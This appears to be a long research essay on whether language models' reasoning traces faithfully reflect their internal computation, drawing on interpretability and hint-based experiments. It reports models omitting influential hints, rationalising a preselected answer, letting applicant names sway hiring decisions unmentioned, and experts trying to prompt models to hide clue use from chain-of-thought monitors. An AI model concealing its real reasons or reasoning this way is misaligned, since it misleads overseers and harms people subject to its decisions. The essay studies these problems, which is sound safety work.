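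These features influenced the whole line. They helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the planned word at any token other than the line break had no effect.

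The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku wasn't planning or because their substitute had no feature for the planned word. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several other models and reports planning circuits similar to Haiku's.

The rhyme is a concrete example of the lookahead that Blondel and colleagues' proof allows, in which a token's probability depends on what can follow it. It also shows that training to predict the next token can teach planning, although Haiku, as a chatbot, had further training too. But the rhyme does little to decide between the two accounts. "Rabbit" sounds like "grab it" and goes well with carrots, so the network could have found it by association. The planned word then limits the words before it, but that isn't evidence of a general rule like the one connecting Ann and Cal.

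### Adding 36 and 59

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku gets 95 without carrying a 1, by combining two calculations that it does in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and features that act like an entry in an addition table find that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

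Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had found the answer, and it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in this version of the conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. Its explanation is valid, because the steps do give 95, but it isn't faithful to how Haiku got the answer. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

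This closely fits the prediction account's view of explanations. However, Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the answer could not have depended on it. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later passes could have used that 1, as they did in 8493 × 7. The case shows that a model can misdescribe a calculation it did in a single pass, but it can't show that a model ignores steps it writes before answering.

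The calculation itself also looks fairly rule-like, because the network reuses it in texts that look nothing like sums. The features that add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active when Haiku predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and years in academic references. In a reference to the journal *Polymer*, the year depends on the volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Many people also memorise single-digit sums, so a lookup table here doesn't show that the model can't add.

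### Which internal states can be put into words?

Haiku's description of its addition raises the question of which of its internal states a model can describe at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word that is a single token, they looked for a pattern of activations that generally makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later. If h is the list of activations at one layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, they calculated

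word scores = W × J × h.

Here J is a table of how much a small change in h changes the final-layer activations, at the current token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. W is the table the network uses to turn final-layer activations into word scores. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to the word "spider" in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

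The researchers call the set of patterns for words J-space. Typically about 25 of these patterns were active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test the patterns' importance, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the model's choice with another from the same category, using either the J-space part of the new concept's activations or the rest. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time with the J-space part and 5% of the time with the rest.

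J-space also mattered for silent reasoning. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has first needs to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When another Claude model, Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's word list at successively later layers. In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, turning "coming fight" into "morning light".

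But the network also uses information that isn't in J-space. No numbers appeared there while Claude was tracking the length of a line to predict where it would break. When the researchers asked for the length of one line, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". They then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, and the model answered "65". But the same swap didn't move the line breaks when the model was continuing the text. Similarly, after the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in Spanish.

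A model's description of itself can therefore depend on different activations from the behaviour it describes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), an invited response, connects this with the addition case. People can often report on slow, step-by-step thinking but make up explanations for more automatic processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suspect that language models have a similar limit, but they add that there isn't yet enough evidence for this. Testing it for addition would require checking whether the approximate and last-digit calculations take place outside J-space.

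The researchers also ablated the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, sparing those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero, although the model could still classify text and extract answers from it. Performance on school word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model doesn't have to hold steps in J-space if it writes them down. This supports the constraint account, because the written text seems to take the place of internal state the model would otherwise need.

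Some evidence for these findings comes from models other than Anthropic's. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Brauer and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to look for the values that DeepSeek V3 computes over filler tokens, and found them at the same layers and positions as a simpler method did.

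### How symbolic are these mechanisms?

A symbol in a computer program means the same thing whatever value it holds. To test whether the network's symbols work this way, Yang and colleagues trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens, then used it on completely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98% of the time, but the activations that carried the roles also contained some information about the particular tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the network probably only approximates the three-stage procedure.

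They suggest this could explain why language models, like people, do better on some logic problems than on others with the same form but different subject matter. It could also contribute to errors like GPT-4o's "ranker" for "rakibo", if information about familiar words affects a procedure that should ignore it. Nobody has tested that link, and the formula for training with reward can by itself explain a bias towards familiar text.

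A program can also pass the same symbol to many different operations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each time the model gave the right answer for China. They repeated the test with months, animals and number words, using 16 operations in all. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Some may have failed because the lens found the wrong pattern, but on this evidence the patterns are much less reliable than variables in a program.

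Symbols are also all-or-nothing, so a country in a sentence is either France or China, not 60% of one and 40% of the other. The researchers tested whether the network treats countries this way by giving it a mixture of the input numbers for two of them. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had noted that activity in J-space is "spiky", with a few patterns much stronger than the rest, which is what they would expect from a continuous system imitating discrete symbols.

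The constraint account can be true even if the symbols are imperfect. In the dinner puzzle, each broken rule only made a guest list less probable, and the right list was still the most probable. An approximate mechanism can satisfy most constraints on content in the same way, although its errors will add up over a long trace. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* aims to explain both the unexpected success of transformers at handling symbols and their significant limitations.

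Yang and colleagues go further and call their results "strikingly at odds" with descriptions of language models as "approximate retrieval" engines. This seems right if "retrieval" means recalling passages from training, since no training text would contain the answer for most random combinations of tokens. Their third stage is also a kind of retrieval, but it fetches a token from the prompt based on that token's role. The network probably learned to do this by predicting text full of repetition, as a defender of the prediction account could point out. But that explains where the mechanism came from, and the two accounts differ on what it does.

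A more serious worry is that researchers find symbols because they choose tasks where symbols are easy to find. Tasks involving repeated tokens or truth values have obvious variables, so researchers know in advance what to look for. Nobody knows which variables to look for when a model chooses a proof strategy or decides that an argument won't work. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks that break cleanly into steps, and the Jacobian lens in its basic form detects only concepts that match a single token.

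The positive results still count as evidence despite this selection, because the methods can fail to find an expected mechanism. For example, researchers found no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2, and almost no sign in Mistral of the middle-layer shift from truth values to variables. One clear case is also enough to refute the claim that next-token training can never produce a mechanism that works with roles and values. But because of the selection, we can't infer that most of a model's reasoning works this way.

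Gurnee and colleagues' ablations covered a broader sample, including ordinary text and fourteen kinds of task. At most points in ordinary text, removing the strongest J-space patterns changed the model's predictions much less than it did on the two-step questions. Most prediction of ordinary text therefore seems to need little of the internal state the model uses for silent reasoning. But the network can count the characters in a line without using J-space, and counting follows an exact rule, so we can't conclude that prediction without J-space is loose pattern matching.

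Most of this evidence also comes from short prompts that a model answers without writing any steps. The same heads that fetch "false" from a stated fact could fetch "Ann does not come" from an earlier line of a trace. Kudo and colleagues' experiments suggest that something similar happens in short traces. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the organisation they found persists with longer chains, natural language or written intermediate steps, all of which are normal in reasoning models' traces.

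## Do traces report what moved the answer?

Following a network's internal workings through thousands of written words is still very hard, but without looking inside the network, researchers can check whether a trace mentions a hint that changed the answer. They add the hint to the prompt (in the dinner puzzle, it could be the remark that the host expects Ann and Cal), compare the answers with and without it, and then read the trace.

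Turpin, Michael, and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They planted biases in the prompt, for example by arranging the answers in a positional pattern or attributing one answer to an authority. The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar cases that differed in the planted feature. The feature changed the answers, but the traces didn't mention it.

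### How often do traces mention a hint?

In the best-known test of reasoning models, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

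Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted it as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint.

| What the hint says | Answers it changed | Traces that openly relied on it |
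| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question give this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

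The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chen, Benton and colleagues got 39% for R1, but Young got 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to R1 and a broader standard for what counts as a mention could explain Young's higher figure.

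In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same traces and concluded that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. For the professor's opinion, a method that starts with a keyword search counted 97.3% of traces as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. A trace that mentions the professor but then argues from the subject matter can count as faithful under the first method but not under Sonnet.

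A changed answer also doesn't prove that the hint changed it, because a model can answer differently when asked the same question again. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 difficult science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, but got 16 of those right on the second.

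Suppose a hint gives the right answer to questions a model first got wrong. The model switches to the right answer on 60 of them, but would have switched on 30 of those without the hint. Even if its trace mentioned the hint every time the hint had an effect, the measured rate of mentions would be only 50%. Young's figures are less affected by this problem because a model is less likely to switch to one particular wrong option by chance. But there were still 186 such switches with Young's sixth type of hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. If chance produced about as many for the hint about an earlier conversation, it would account for over a quarter of the 650 changed answers in the table's first row.

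People who read only a model's final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned than people who read its trace. In a rougher keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them in their traces. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models on questions that each model usually answered correctly. Dhoot measured how often a model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose that option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's raw traces private, so that model's figure probably comes from summaries, and the full traces may mention the hint more often. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most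 often and was about average at mentioning them.

Traces can also leave out causes that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the opposite when the question swaps the two names, and give a different kind of argument each time. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still sometimes.

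### A small push at each sentence

An unmentioned hint could act only at the end, by overriding the trace's reasoning, or it could steer the trace itself. Macar and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who also resampled sentences to measure their effects, tested these possibilities by moving text from one prompt to another.

They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences,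 the first three, and so on.

The more of the trace was copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, even though the hint was no longer there. The hint therefore did not act only at the end. The rate usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence. In one example from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the same experiments, the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence trace raise the rate from 10% to 30%.

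Small effects like these can add up to a large one. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each sentence multiplies the odds by 1.2. The first sentence raises the probability to only 12%, but after 20 sentences it is 81%.

The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, which weakens the gradual rise as evidence about hints. A trace that argues for a wrong answer will lead the model towards that answer whether or not a hint prompted the argument. If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the hinted traces that reach it would probably have reached it without the hint.

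Two other findings connect the push to the hint more directly. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the model seems to have reconsidered less. The sentences that most raised the rate of the hinted answer also tended to be ones the hint had made more probable.

Here the stated arguments do affect the answer, since they lead to it even without the hint, and each may be reasonable. The hint influences which arguments the model writes. This differs from lying about one's reasons, which means having one set of reasons and stating another. Macar and colleagues call it "nudged reasoning" and warn that a reader may find no single false statement. In their informal tests, even leading models that could easily answer a question themselves often accepted the biased argument for a wrong answer.

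A study of job applications by the same researchers found a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names typical of different ethnic groups and genders, and decided whether to offer an interview. Its traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men, differences in which sentences appeared in the traces accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, on average. (The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.) One such sentence described the candidate as too senior for the role.

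Some traces look more like rationalisation. Dhoot quotes Claude Opus 4.8 as concluding that the answer should be A and then writing "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The model seems to have chosen D before looking for arguments for it.

### Why leave the hint out?

On the prediction account, a trace is text that is likely to follow the prompt, and such text need not mention what caused it. People writing out answers to exam questions usually argue from the subject matter and seldom add that a professor suggested the answer. A hint can therefore make an answer more likely without making the trace likely to mention the hint.

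On the constraint account, a trace is a workspace that needs to record only what later steps will use. The hint is already in the prompt and available to every later pass, so copying it into the trace adds nothing. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* makes this argument and points out that models mention hints when doing so is useful. They often restate the key points of a prompt at the start, or bring up the professor's suggestion as a reason to reconsider. On this view, a trace that omits the hint is incomplete, which is a milder fault than being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness.

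Both accounts therefore predict omissions, but Young's table is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the constraint account. All five hints state the answer outright, so none takes more work than the others, yet the rates range from 35.5% to 79.4%. The prediction account explains this variation more easily, because people are more likely to remark on a stolen answer key than on their own earlier answer. Training models to be careful about rule-breaking could also produce the variation.

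Another result fits the constraint account better. Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and, as Young reports, it mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the derivation, so the model has to address it, while a helpful hint fits and needs no comment.

### Hints that take work

If a trace holds the results that later steps need, it should show how the model used a hint whenever using it takes several steps. This is the main reply to the hint experiments, whose hints are simple enough for a model to use in a single pass. Traces should be more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps.

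METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It gave each model math problems that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. One clue is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the emails, the answer to the math problem is the pasta's original length plus 4, so the model has to work out 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

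The researchers also had each model decode the clues immediately, with no trace, and counted a clue as requiring writing if the model gave the right number at most 1% of the time. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, only three plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

That figure relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In METR's example, a model gets the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The trace counts as faithful because it contains the calculation, even though the model invented the dream. When METR required models to acknowledge using a clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the experiment is strong evidence that traces show calculations the model can't do in one pass, but much weaker evidence that they show where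 those calculations came from.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked it to guess whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with simple clues that were often missing from the trace.

The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that leading models often accept a nudged argument. METR's problems were too hard for the models, so a trace that relied on a clue usually contained no real derivation. On a multiple-choice question, a model can often build a plausible argument for a wrong option. METR also took its clue-free traces from problems that the models could solve, so o3 may partly have been detecting failed attempts. An error rate of 3.8% is also high if the behaviour is rare. If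 one trace in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for each real case.

The prompts had to strongly encourage the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That encouragement may also make a model more likely to write about the clue. But when expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide what they were doing, they succeeded only with easy clues. One prompt told the model to write like a caveman who feels answers in the stars, and the model attributed its answer to the stars but still wrote out the arithmetic.

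Google DeepMind researchers had found something similar in Gemini models, and Dhoot extended their test to other families. One of Dhoot's hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the answer is the remainder when 26 is divided by 4, which is 2, or C. Models given hints like this hardly ever chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. The rate was at most 5 percentage points above the rate without a hint. But Dhoot points out that this may be because the models couldn't decode the hint or didn't try to, in which case the test is weak evidence of how openly they would have used it.

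Whether a task requires writing also depends on the model. Dhoot compared how well each model decoded various hints with and without a trace. Most models needed a trace to decode the hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. These hints were easier than they look, because they asked only for the product's remainder after division by 4. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model can replace 42,098 × 4,657 with 98 × 57. A task can therefore look long to a reader and still fit into a single pass.

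Models often wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. The rate at which they used a hint without mentioning it stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint type, and it had little relation to how much the model needed its trace. If traces held only what later steps need, they would not include this unneeded decoding. Models may write it because they imitate explained solutions or because of later training, and Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models to avoid detection.

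The reply from difficulty therefore applies much better to long calculations and plans than to biases. METR itself excludes from it judgements that a model can make quickly, such as flattering a user or taking ethnicity into account when reading a résumé. The range of such judgements will grow if models can do more without writing out the steps, as DeepSeek V3 did when it solved chains of equations while outputting only dots. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it out, which would help AI companies report how much a new design increases that amount.

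### Text that no longer does any work

Besides leaving out causes, a trace can include sentences that have no effect on the answer. Reinforcement learning may be one reason, because it rewards the whole output, including any useless sentences. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post, argues that such text can persist after it stops being useful.

The post's main example is a model that decides on loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. Early in training, a trace that mentions the applicant's nationality is more likely to end in the rewarded decision, so training favours such traces. Later the network may learn to go straight from the nationality to the decision in one pass. Traces with and without the mention then earn the same reward, so training stops changing their relative probabilities, as in the formula for training with reward, and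 the mentions remain.

A test of the trained model partly supports this idea. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its trace. When it had to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with slightly different ones. The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the trace was mostly vestigial, which seems too strong. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing without the trace. The trace may have supplied some of the rest, for instance if a stock phrase in it marked Canadian applicants.

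The same process can teach a model to stop mentioning a real cause, without any intent to hide it. In another version of the experiment, the rule was to approve applicants whose net income was below zero. A model that mentions income will normally argue for approving people with more of it, which is the wrong decision under this rule. Traces that ignored or played down income therefore earned more reward, and training made them more common even as the model learned to use income in its decisions.

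A commenter objected that developers who penalise long traces would probably remove most of the useless text. The post's author agreed, but worried that a model might respond by packing its reasoning into fewer words that people couldn't read. More generally, training that rewards or penalises what a trace contains can make the trace less informative.

### Traces that are hard to read

Some traces are already hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and found that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and characters from other scripts into their traces before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were easier to read. The most famous example comes from OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to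 Think in Secret* traces this example to a paper on scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

People disagree about whether such text means anything to the model. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about these traces, argues that o3's phrases can't be an efficient code, because an efficient code wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. They think o3's language drifted because nothing in its training kept it close to ordinary English. But the same discussion compares traces from an earlier stage of training to a person's private notes, which can be unreadable to others and still full of meaning.

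Repetition is inconclusive, because even a meaningless word can give the network room to compute, as dots did for DeepSeek V3. There is also limited evidence that untidy text has some use. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, accuracy fell slightly, although any additional training goal might have had that effect.

Editing the traces could help distinguish the possibilities. If the odd words are a shorthand that stores results, swapping them for other odd words should change the answer. If they only provide room for computation, swapping them should not hurt performance, but deleting them should. If they are left over from training, the model should do just as well without them.

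## What would a faithful reading of a trace require under each account?

A trace in ordinary English is easier to misread than one full of odd words, because readers can take every line at face value without noticing that they are making an assumption. The prediction and constraint accounts justify different assumptions, so they call for different ways of reading.

### A sample or a derivation

On the prediction account, a trace is one draw from a large set of likely texts. Another draw for the dinner puzzle might settle Cal before Ann, or leave out "Wait, check the last rule." A reader should therefore study many traces of the same question. If 30 of 100 traces contain the check, the model's true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. A single trace that contains it shows only that the rate isn't zero. The reader also shouldn't infer beliefs from the wording. Worked solutions often contain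 "wait", so a model trained on them will write it too, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to doubt.

On the constraint account, a trace is a workspace, and a reader can follow it as a derivation. For each line, the reader works out which rules and earlier lines it depends on, whether it follows from them, and what value it passes on. "So Ann does not come" depends on the supposition that Ann comes, the conclusion that Cal would then come, and the rule against having both. It passes on the value "Ann: no", which "so Ben comes" uses. One trace is enough for this reading because the later passes worked only from that trace.

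The advice against inferring anything from "wait" is a little too strict. *Reasoning Theater* used a language model to mark backtracking, reconsideration and stated realisations in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. These occurred almost entirely in responses where a probe also recorded a large shift in the answer the reasoning model favoured, but the evidence was mixed on whether the shift came at the same point as the words. A reader who sees "wait" can therefore infer that the model's favoured answer probably shifted somewhere in the trace, but can't assume it shifted at that point.

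### What would count as faithful?

A faithful trace matches the computation that produced the answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg admit that nobody has a standard way to compare reasoning processes. They identify three assumptions that researchers have relied on instead. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains the same decision in different ways.

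This test is too strict. A model might settle Ann first in one trace and Cal first in another, and reach "Ben and Cal" both times. On the constraint account, both traces can be faithful, because the model read different text on the way to each answer and so did different computations. The variation is more worrying on the prediction account, because the same answer could follow almost any derivation. Testing whether the answer depends on the derivation requires changing lines in each trace and seeing what happens to the answer, not just comparing the two traces.

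*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more specific goal of explaining AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is true. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active in a network. "Ann" and "comes" could both be active whether the network represents that Ann is coming, represents that she isn't, or merely supposes that she is. The dinner trace depends on supposition, because it opens with "Suppose Ann comes." When DeepSeek-R1 kept using a value from a branch it had abandoned, it was treating a supposition as a fact.

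Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", which records a system's most relevant attitudes over time, preferably with links from each one to the reasons for it. Chalmers uses "attitude" loosely enough to cover a thermostat's target temperature, so keeping a log doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind. Chalmers has three doubts about using a trace as a ready-made log, even though it is already in sentences: traces are often unfaithful, they probably leave out important attitudes, and they can only help with systems that reason by writing. If a model answers directly and then writes an explanation, the explanation played no part in the answer, and the original problem of getting the model to report its states accurately remains.

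The constraint account partly answers the charge that traces are unfaithful, since a line that later passes use is at least part of the process. It doesn't address the omissions, because later passes could use every line in a trace even if most of the work done in each pass remained unwritten. *Reasoning Theater* relates the omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, in which a cooperative speaker tries to give listeners the information they need. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward a model for doing this.

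### Five requirements for a single line

These points suggest five requirements a line should meet before a reader treats it as a faithful record. The table applies them to the line "So Ann does not come."

| Requirement | Test | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raw trace is available | Confirm that the model itself produced this line | The public text is a summary, and the model never wrote the line |
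| The line affects the answer | Remove or reverse the line, let the model continue many times, and compare the guest lists | The model works out Ann's absence again, so a line it used looks useless |
| The words mean the same to the model as to the reader | Change "Ann or Ben comes" to "Ann comes or Ben stays away", and see whether the conclusion about Ben reverses | The model treats the line only as a cue for "so Ben comes" |
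| Nothing unmentioned did the work | Rename the guests, reorder the rules, and delete remarks such as whom the host expects | The real cause is something the experimenter didn't think to change |
| The reader judges validity separately | Check the line against the four rules alone | The line is correct, so the reader assumes that it is also faithful |

The line passes the validity check because if Ann came, Cal would too, and the two may not both come. The other requirements depend on the model, so the same words could meet them in one model but not in another.

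Testing whether a line affects the answer is harder than it looks. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 traces from four models that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. One standard score removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer, all steps) − P(answer, step i removed)|,

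where T is the number of steps. Faithful traces should score higher, because the answer is supposed to depend on their steps. In fact they scored lower. When the answer was correct, the average was 0.23 for traces that the annotators considered faithful and about 0.41 for those they considered made up after the fact.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, while a model that relies on a made-up justification can't. This would certainly apply to the dinner puzzle, where the model could restore a deleted "So Ann does not come" in a single pass from the lines before it. Reversing the line is therefore a better test than deleting it, although the model may then detect the contradiction and reject the change. Resampling until the idea stays out of the trace is better still, but it takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations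 per sentence, a trace of average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study would need over 14,000.

The reversed scores could also mean the labels are wrong. The annotators could see only the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against measuring faithfulness by human judgement.

For the requirement about meaning, Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. Under the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, and under the *use* principle, it represents whatever later processing treats it as being about. Both principles also apply to written lines. Across many puzzles, a model should write "Ann does not come" when the rules exclude Ann and rarely otherwise, and its later lines should treat her as absent. If a model had learned to write "does not come" for guests who do come, and to read it back that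 way, it could still solve every puzzle, like the program that adds ten to each Catalan number, but its lines would fail both tests.

The two principles can conflict, and neither is enough alone. A state can carry information that nothing uses, and the way a state is used often fits several interpretations. If a model goes from "Ann does not come" to "so Ben comes", the first line could mean that Ann is absent or merely that Ben is next. Reversing the rule about Ben distinguishes these readings, because if the line means that Ann is absent, the model should then conclude that Ben does not come.

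No finite set of tests can rule out every unmentioned influence on an answer. An experimenter can delete the remark about whom the host expects and find that the line remains, but this rules out only that remark. Looking inside the network may help. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed articles from the prompts of a model that predicts events. In 107 cases the forecast moved but the written reasoning did not. A probe of the model's activations moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. So the activations held information about the change that the text lacked. However, the probe didn't identify the missing article as the cause, and comparing the two runs had already shown that the forecast moved.

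Keeping validity separate is also difficult in practice. In FaithCoT-Bench, 69% of the traces that annotators labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, which matched or beat every formula they tested. GPT-4o-mini, judging the text, scored 0.78 overall, 0.83 on traces with correct answers and 0.68 on traces with wrong ones. None of the formulas did detectably better than chance on the traces with wrong answers.

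A detector trained on such labels could do fairly well just by recognising mistakes, even though a trace containing an honest mistake can still be faithful. A sound derivation can also be unfaithful, and *SIFT* (2026) counts it as such if the model reached the answer through a shortcut. The paper points out that a detector with access to the network might pick up that the answer was fixed before the trace began.

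### When companies publish only summaries

Without the raw trace, outsiders can't properly test most of the other requirements. To measure a line's effect, they need to cut the model's own text at that line and have the same model continue. They need that text for the tests of meaning too. A summary can also hide a mistake. Suppose the model wrote "If Ben comes, Cal comes. Cal comes, so Ben comes", which wrongly reverses the rule. A helpful summariser could replace this with the valid argument "Ann or Ben comes, and Ann does not, so Ben comes", and the reader would not see the mistake.

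Summaries also make omissions harder to interpret. If traces mention an influential hint 70% of the time and summaries keep half of those mentions, someone reading only the summaries will learn of the hint 35% of the time. A mention in a summary is still informative, since a summariser is unlikely to invent one.

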